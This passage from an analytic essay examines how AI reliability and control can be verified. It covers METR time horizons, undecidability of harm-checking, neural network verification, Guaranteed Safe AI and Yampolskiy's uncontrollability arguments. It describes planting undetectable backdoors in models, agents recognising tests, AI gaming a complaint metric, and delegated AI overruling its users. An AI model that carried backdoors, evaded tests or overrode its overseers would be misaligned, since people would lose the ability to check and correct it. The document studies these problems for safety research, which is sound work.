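For p = 0.99 the multiplier is about 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours becomes a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even 99% reliability is modest by engineering standards, since an agent that does a hundred such tasks a week would fail about once a week.

Ord's model can be compared with measured 80% horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so his formula gives 19 minutes at 80%. METR measured 15, which he considered within the margin of error. But the formula always makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Less evidence is available for newer models. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, from the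 news aggregator Blockchain.News, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of over three hours, though this report is weak evidence. The formula would predict just over five hours from a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts that a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), describes the data better. Here s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls with time if k is less than 1, and the estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. METR fits yet another curve, the log-logistic, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. All three can pass through 50% at 16 hours and still disagree about the rest:

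| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 s | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 1 s | 58 s |

The measured 80% horizons mostly lie between the log-logistic and Weibull columns. At 99%, the data don't determine which curve to use, and Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

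Zhao proves that a mix of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same falling curve, so a curve of this kind doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it works. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, with equal numbers of both. It completes about 63% of ten-minute tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, it would then complete about 6% of one-hour tasks. It actually completes 27%, nearly all of them easy, even though its chance of failing per minute stays the same throughout each task.

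Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2t. Zhao compares these two probabilities in METR's data and finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the older data set, the comparison even suggests a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

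Zhao concludes that someone has to observe the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to this, with 10,664 runs on generated tasks of varying length. It compared only three curves: a geometric decline, which a constant hazard produces, a straight line, and a threshold. The geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failing. A threshold is worse for testers because they can't predict the failure from a clean record on shorter tasks.

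High reliability may still be achievable. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates and expects the same at higher levels. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. At METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, this lag is under four years, and it is shorter if progress is faster. Most failures in these tasks are harmless, so horizons are weak evidence of how often an agent does something disastrous.

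### Measuring reliability directly

Time horizons mix an agent's ability with its reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two with twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They ran each agent on every task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

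| Group | What the metrics measure | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same across runs | Outcomes vary in all models; agents choose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | How much success drops after faults, format changes or rewording | Most models handle faults and new formats well; many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence is more accurate than before; telling successes from failures has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
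| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that having more ways to solve a task makes a model's behaviour vary more from run to run.

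These scores don't measure the probability that an agent will do the required job. Outcome consistency, for instance, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task, while one that fails all five scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistent failure is useful to know about, since people can avoid giving the agent that task, but it doesn't make the agent reliable.

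The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. By this formula, an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. The number of trials also limits what the tests can establish. An agent with no violations in all 130 runs on τ-bench could still have a violation rate of up to 2.3%, or up to about 11% if violations depend only on the task. A language model judged the runs and may have missed some violations.

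The metrics don't cover evaluation awareness or deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems that act on the outside world or retain memory also need tests of recoverability and governability. Those properties are closer to the subject of this debate because they concern what people can still do after something has gone wrong.

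### What knowledge of the system can add

However, people don't have to rely on testing alone to judge an AI's reliability. They know how its makers trained it, and they can limit what it has access to and examine its internal workings. Limits on access can rule out some failures without any trials, as with the spam filter that can't delete messages. A formal proof can do the same where one is available.

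Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity to work out what it computes, could help most where tests are weakest. Running more tests doesn't help if an agent can recognise all of them, but inspecting its internal activity might reveal the mechanism it uses to recognise them, or give reason to think it has no such mechanism.

How much this adds depends on how far people can trust the inspection. Littlewood and Strigini suggest combining a test with an assumption cautiously, by counting the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. Suppose three million tests without a failure support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, provided the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and an inspection leaves a one in 1,000 chance that it doesn't. The combined limit is then about one in 1,000. That is far better than no limit, but a thousand times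 worse than the tests alone seemed to support, and further tests would barely improve it.

The inspection method must also be tested. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 hidden faults, researchers would have to try it on about 3,000 models with planted faults and detect every fault. Even then, the result would apply to an advanced AI only if its faults resembled the planted ones.

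## What undecidability proofs say about verifying AI

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, so it can sometimes establish what no amount of testing could. But *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checker can work out for every program, in finite time and without mistakes, whether running it would harm anyone. The proof builds on an older one about a simpler question, whether a program ever stops.

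### The halting problem

Some programs clearly stop, such as one that counts from 1 to 10, and some clearly never do, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number. For others, it is much harder to tell. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, and nobody knows whether it is. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

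The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose someone had a halting-checker H that was always right. They could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever.

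When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no halting-checker can always be right. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what is listed.

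The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means no single algorithm solves it for every input. Many individual cases are still easy, like the program that counts to 10.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost every question about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

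No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the letter X. For any program T and input I, someone can write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when T stops on I, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints X would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, as Melo and colleagues make clear. Alfonseca and colleagues describe it too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Having more than a hundred lines is a non-trivial property, since some programs have it and others don't, but anyone can check it by counting.

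### A harm-checker would be a halting-checker

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction with harm in place of the letter X:

1. Suppose there is an algorithm Harm that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then carries out a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
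3. T cannot harm anyone by itself, because it only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker, with T and I as its input. If the answer is "harmful", T stops on I. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

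Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the proof to work. It's enough that someone could write it.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to determine whether the machine would harm people, and no algorithm can do that in every case. For this result, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other computer and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation.

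They also claim that a harm-checker would have to simulate the program it checks. This claim isn't true in general, and the proof doesn't depend on it. For example, someone may be able to tell from a program's code that it never sends anything over the network, without running or simulating it. The theorem covers every possible method of checking, including methods that only read the code.

### What the theorem leaves possible

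The theorem means that any algorithm for detecting harm must fail on some programs, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. This is true even if the computer is faster or the checker is a very intelligent AI, as long as that AI runs an algorithm.

However, a checker's failures can all be refusals of harmless programs. Suppose a checker spends a day looking for a proof that a program is harmless, approves the program if it finds one, and refuses it otherwise. If the assumptions behind its proofs are true, this checker never approves a harmful program. The theorem implies that every checker of this kind will refuse some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, because their control strategy has to let every harmless program run. But people who want sufficient control can accept some unnecessary refusals. They need the checker to approve some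 programs useful enough to be worth having, and the theorem doesn't address whether it would.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. For example, suppose a program plays tic-tac-toe and always makes the same move in the same position. If it moves second, its opponent has nine possible first moves, then at most seven, five, three and one, so there are at most 945 games. If it moves first, there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384. A computer can play all of these games, at most 1,329, in an instant and establish whether the program ever loses.

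Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. Using a general-purpose language doesn't rule out verification, since someone could write the tic-tac-toe player in the same language. The input is a more serious problem. If an AI agent runs any code that people send it, and that code can do harm, then harm is undecidable even for that single fixed program, because its input can include HaltHarm. Its designers can avoid this by restricting what the code can access or how long it can run.

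*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and claims that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable because of Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. These results still leave some things about such models predictable. A computer that can run any program but is connected only to a lamp may turn the lamp on and off unpredictably, but it won't open the front door. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is true of a method meant to work for every program, but the check on the tic-tac-toe player gives a complete guarantee about its moves, provided the computer works properly. Yampolskiy's wider case against controllability also draws on undecidability, so it raises the same question of whether a result about all programs applies to the ones people would actually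 build.

### How difficulty grows with size

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions can be even for tiny programs. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape and has a fixed number of internal states, a number that roughly measures the size of its program. The busy beaver for a given number of states is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping.

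When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved which five-state machine runs longest before stopping. The record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines were still running, and nobody had proved that they would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof that the record holder runs longest. The six-state problem is far harder. One six-state machine, found in 2010, takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop.

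No single algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the question may still be answerable for any given number, but the methods needed must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. They suggest that checking a superintelligent machine for harm would be harder still, because such a machine would be vastly larger. But finding the busy beaver requires settling the hardest cases of each size, whereas engineers can choose a design that is easy to check. For example, a program with a million lines that each print one word obviously stops, despite its length.

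### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues argue that people should build AI systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. They begin with a small set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. People could build any number of systems this way, and each would have the property.

Their main example is halting. A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. In principle, a computer could run the network on every one and give each output to a "judge", a function that returns true if the output is acceptable for that input. It is then decidable whether the network always behaves acceptably.

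An easier option is to run the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a standard output that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, however the network works inside, but the judge may still accept a harmful output. For example, a program that recommends drug doses could cap every dose at 50 milligrams, but 50 might still be too much for a child.

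Halting is harder to guarantee for an AI agent than for a language model alone. A language model produces text until it produces an end marker, and the software around it stops it after a fixed number of steps if no marker appears. An agent runs the model inside another loop of acting and looking at the result, and this loop may never end. Even if the judge approves each action, the actions together may be unacceptable. For example, an agent could empty a bank account through a thousand payments that each looked reasonable.

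Melo and colleagues propose two ways to make such systems stop. One is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The other is to give the system a utility function with a growing penalty for running time, such as

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. If no reward exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the penalty outweighs every possible reward after about 46 hours. The counter is the safer choice because it works whatever the system aims at. The penalty works only if the system really does maximise U, and whether an AI pursues the goal its makers gave it is part of what they need to verify.

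A system that always halts can still be unsafe, since a program that stops after one second can do harm within that second. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. If an agent halts and later restarts using notes it left for itself, the two runs form a longer process, and checking each separately may not be enough. Proofs about an AI that designs its own successor raise further problems.

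Every real computer has finite memory, so halting is, strictly speaking, decidable for all of them, but deciding it can take an impractical amount of computation. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ states, and if it runs for more steps than that without new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. For one million bits, 2ᴹ has more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of states nearer to 2⁸⁰, which a machine checking a billion billion states a second could get through in two weeks.

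### Verifying a neural network

Testing every input is infeasible even for small neural networks. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Verification tools instead analyze whole ranges of inputs at once.

Here is a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, two internal units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they include the case where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, which never happens.

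A more exact method splits the inputs at the point where a unit switches on. When x is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero and y equals x, so y is at most 0.5. When x is greater than 0.5, y is x − (x − 0.5), which equals 0.5. The claim is therefore true for all of the infinitely many values of x.

Each unit of this kind can be on or off, so checking a network with k of them may require up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The number is often smaller in practice, because many combinations never occur and a tool can use rough ranges where they are good enough, splitting into separate cases only where they aren't. Like the cautious checker described above, a tool that runs out of time fails to approve some networks that have the property.

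Whether a network can be verified depends as much on the property being checked as on the network's size. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that without a model of the world, a verifier can only establish relations between a system's inputs and outputs. It could prove, for example, that changing a few pixels never changes how a network classifies a certain image, but not that following the network's advice won't injure anyone, because that depends on what happens after the output.

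### Hidden behaviour in networks that always halt

Checking a network's behaviour may be infeasible even when the network always halts and people can read every number in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this for backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company can sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

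Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can provably give any model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect if testers can only query the model. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. For two simple types of network, the backdoor remains undetectable even if testers have the complete network and its training data.

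Undetectable backdoors limit what verification can achieve. Suppose an honest trainer could make networks whose answers never change when the input changes slightly, and a malicious trainer could make undetectably backdoored versions of them. An efficient verifier that approved the honest networks would also have to approve nearly all of the backdoored ones, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. If it rejected the backdoored networks, it would have to reject nearly all of the honest ones too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to a class of deep networks, with backdoors that even unlimited computing power would hardly help detect.

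These results show that full access to a network is not always enough to work out what it will do. They concern backdoors that someone plants on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour that nobody can find.

People may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers, starting again from zero when it passes some limit, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find 17 + 25, a user can pick a random number u, have the program work out 17 + u and 25 − u, and then have it add the two results. The program gets all three answers right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct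 sum, even if the program is always wrong about 17 + 25 itself.

This works because addition has a simple structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for cases where the correct answers lie close to a function such as a linear or polynomial one. It is much less clear what the equivalent structure would be for an AI that gives legal advice or manages a factory.

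Some backdoors are also easier to reconstruct than others. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the method is of little use to someone who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor.

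### Guaranteed Safe AI

If people can't verify a model, they may still be able to verify each thing it proposes to do. This is one version of what Dalrymple and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. All of them have three parts:

| Part | What it provides | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of how the AI's outputs will affect the world | A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands | A model that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
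| Safety specification | A definition of which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A formal definition of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Evidence that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic rules and a ban on collisions. The world model would describe the car, the road and how other people may behave. The verifier would have to show that the car follows the rules in every situation the model allows, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. While the car drives, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they didn't, a simpler backup system would bring the car to a safe stop, since just switching off the controller could cause a crash.

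Undecidability is not a serious obstacle to verifying AI, because nobody needs a verifier that works for every program. The AI's makers have to supply a proof with the system or plan, and people don't use it without one. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people could let an AI they don't trust search for it. In 2024, guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software still took a great deal of specialist work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI could take over much of it.

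### Modelling the world

Every such guarantee is relative to the world model, and the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

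(1 − ε)ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same as for a constant failure rate. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, the guarantee falls to 37% in less than 12 days. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion. Someone would have to justify that figure, and testing would run into the same limits as it does for aircraft software. The proof moves the problem of rare failures from the AI to the model, which helps only if people understand the model better than they understand the AI.

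Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against them. This is their weakest reply, because an AI could know enough to do serious harm in one way without anyone having a model that covers every way it could do harm. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

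Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, instead of predicting it, the model could specify a set of things people might do, and the verifier could require the system to be safe for all of them. But a large set can make the system useless. If any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car would have to hardly move to guarantee that it never hits one.

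Researchers are also working on models that an AI learns for itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build and keep updating a symbolic version of what they learn, which people could analyse formally. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, observes that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a world model safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. A driving model that is right 99.9% of the time could also be wrong whenever there is ice.

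### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

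An AI can improve a measurable substitute for harm without reducing the harm itself. The number of complaints may be a reasonable guide to how much harm a service does, but an AI told to reduce complaints could do so by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either, because even unlimited data on behaviour can fit different sets of preferences.

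Specifications are more realistic for narrow properties or for whole systems. It is very hard to define what it means for a camera system to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but much easier to define what it means for a car not to hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote off-switch that provably works. The off-switch would let people stop an AI whose behaviour they could not verify, and proving that it works doesn't require a definition of harm. The proof would still depend on an accurate model of the hardware. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines those systems ran on.

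## Yampolskiy's case that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Undecidability is one of many reasons he gives. He published a revised version of the argument as an article in 2022 and returned to it in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

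He states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. He begins the article by claiming that nobody can *fully* control advanced AI, and ends it by claiming that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version published in Daily Philosophy, he writes that no version of human control over AI is achievable. His arguments support the first claim much better than the other two.

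### The control problem and its worst case

Yampolskiy collected dozens of definitions of the control problem and related terms and combined them into the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. A solution has to provide safety, control and the benefits together. If humanity gave up the benefits, it could easily stay safe and in control by not building a superintelligence.

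He asks this question about the hardest case he can identify, a superintelligence that repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. His reasons are that anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones, that people will eventually have to face this case, and that they will get only one chance at it.

This choice makes sense for someone looking for a solution, since a treatment that cured every cancer would cure the mild ones too. But it limits what a proof of impossibility can show, because mild cancers could be curable even if no treatment cured every cancer. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, calling a fixed tic-tac-toe program fully controllable and leaving the cases between it and the hardest one to future work. The hardest case also arises only if someone builds it, and he thinks governments should consider banning some kinds of AI.

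### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for the passenger to say anything.

| Kind of control | How the AI treats orders | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Follows them almost literally | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
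| Implicit | Follows them with some common sense | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out what the person probably wants | Drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Decides for itself what is best for the person | Stops at a gym, because the passenger could use a workout |

He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually drops.

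His main argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Solving the control problem means having both safety and control with complete certainty.
2. Any AI that people try to control is under explicit, implicit, aligned or delegated control.
3. Explicit control can't be complete, because some orders are impossible to obey, and literal obedience isn't safe.
4. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, and its values will differ from people's.
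5. Implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

If all five premises are true, nobody can solve the control problem as he defines it. But the first premise sets a standard that hardly any technology meets, since nobody is completely certain even that a car's brakes will work.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy models his argument against explicit control on the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He imagines giving an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed. If it disobeys, it has done what the order says, so it has obeyed. He concludes that the AI escapes control either way.

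The paradox arises only if the order refers to itself. The car's AI can obey "Disobey my next order" by driving on when the passenger then says "Stop". It breaks the second order, but only because the two orders conflict, as "turn left" and "turn right" would. So the argument shows that no machine can obey every order or set of orders that people can put into words.

Being unable to obey the order "Disobey!" is a very small loss of control, because the order doesn't describe any state the car could be in. Yampolskiy distinguishes it from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is impossible to carry out but doesn't require disobedience. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a result, because neither order describes a possible one. A car that replies "I can't do that" and then stops when told to stop is still under the passenger's control. Engineers can also avoid the paradox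 by building a car that understands only "stop", "left" and "right".

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the article objected that its arguments are mostly about unusual meanings of the terms rather than what matters in them. This is a fair objection to the paradox, and Yampolskiy's later work with Brcic adds to it. They observe that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control explicitly, including a person, and even to people's control over themselves. A sergeant who orders a recruit to disobey creates the same contradiction but still commands the platoon. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the result counter-intuitive and ask for a more formal account of explicit control.

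A better argument against explicit control is that literal obedience is dangerous. A car that obeys an order to stop in the middle of a highway may get its passenger killed. Orders can also be ambiguous, and the person giving them may be malicious. Yampolskiy points out that if any user can control an AI, its makers don't control it. If the AI instead refuses malicious orders, everyone loses some freedom in how they use it. These are real problems, but they show that control isn't enough for safety, not that it's impossible. Banks deal with a similar problem by limiting which payments each employee can authorise.

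### Leaving decisions to the AI

Yampolskiy's criticism of delegated control focuses on a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

Yampolskiy calls present humanity H₀ and the extrapolated version H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. He argues that their values would differ so much that present people would never accept a sudden switch from one to the other. An AI acting for H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ would therefore have to overrule present people or change them until they agreed. The extrapolated people might even decide that nobody should have children. He cites philosopher Thomas Metzinger's scenario in which a superintelligence with the goal of reducing suffering concludes that nobody can suffer from not existing,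 so non-existence is best for everyone.

Yampolskiy also argues that an ideal adviser would be of little use to people if it shared their values and unsafe if it didn't. But an adviser that shares their values can be very useful if it knows more than they do. For example, a patient and a doctor may both want the patient to recover, but only the doctor knows which drug will help.

An AI could also extrapolate someone's wishes without replacing that person. Someone choosing between two closed boxes would probably want the one they would choose if they could see inside, and an AI could give them that box without first changing what they know. People's better-informed selves might also want their present selves to make their own decisions. Yampolskiy's worry is more serious when the extrapolation changes people's values as well as their knowledge, and it may be hard to extrapolate one without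 the other.

Yampolskiy is right that delegated control leaves people without control, since the passenger never asked to go to the gym. They might still be safe, and he acknowledges that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily mean an existential risk. But as with the benevolent AI, people would need good evidence of the AI's values before giving up the ability to correct it.

### Between obedience and delegation

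Most realistic designs fall between literal obedience and complete delegation, but Yampolskiy spends only a few sentences on them. He describes implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. In his example, reported by SciTechDaily, a person orders an AI to do something and the AI says "no" because it is trying to do what the person really wants. He concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

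The conflict arises when an order is harmful, because the AI must then either carry it out or refuse. Most orders don't create this conflict. For example, if a passenger asks a self-driving car to stop at a rest stop, the car can both respect and protect the passenger by stopping there.

A better system can provide more safety and more control, even when the two conflict. Suppose a passenger tells a car to stop. One car recognises only rest stops as safe places and takes ten minutes to reach one. Another also recognises a wide shoulder and stops there in 20 seconds. The second car follows the order much more closely and, if it judges shoulders well, is no less safe.

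People can also have different kinds of control over different decisions. A passenger might let a car choose the route and speed but have a brake pedal that works whatever the car's software does. The passenger then delegates control over the route and speed but keeps explicit control over stopping. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't cover this arrangement, which isn't a compromise between the two kinds of control. The LessWrong commenter similarly objects that Yampolskiy considers two extremes of a space with many dimensions and dismisses the rest without showing that nothing in it could work.

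The article claims to show that none of the four kinds of control can provide safety and control with certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy are more cautious in their survey. They count only explicit control as shown to be impossible, and say that the other three need more research, including on how each trades control against risk.

In the article, Yampolskiy draws control falling and autonomy rising as an AI becomes more capable, though he gives no data for either curve. He then makes a large concession, granting all that many of his opponents want: people could find a balance by trading some capability for some control, and such a system could still be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

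### Impossibility results from other fields

Linda Linsefors, whose feedback appears alongside von Wendt and Ellen's summary, thinks the summary focuses on some of the article's weakest parts and undersells the survey of impossibility results. This survey takes up much of the article and covers control theory, computer science, economics and other fields. It includes Rice's theorem and the good regulator theorem. Yampolskiy reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem known to be unsolvable, controlling AI is impossible too.

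This reasoning is valid, but it works only if control requires solving the smaller problem. For example, Yampolskiy cites work showing that evaluating the ethical consequences of actions becomes exponentially harder as the number of agents, the number of options and the time horizon grow. If ten agents each choose among ten actions at each of five steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and an AI that had to check them all before acting could never act. But chess also has far too many possible games to check, and computers play it extremely well. Control requires avoiding seriously harmful outcomes, which may be possible without examining every sequence.

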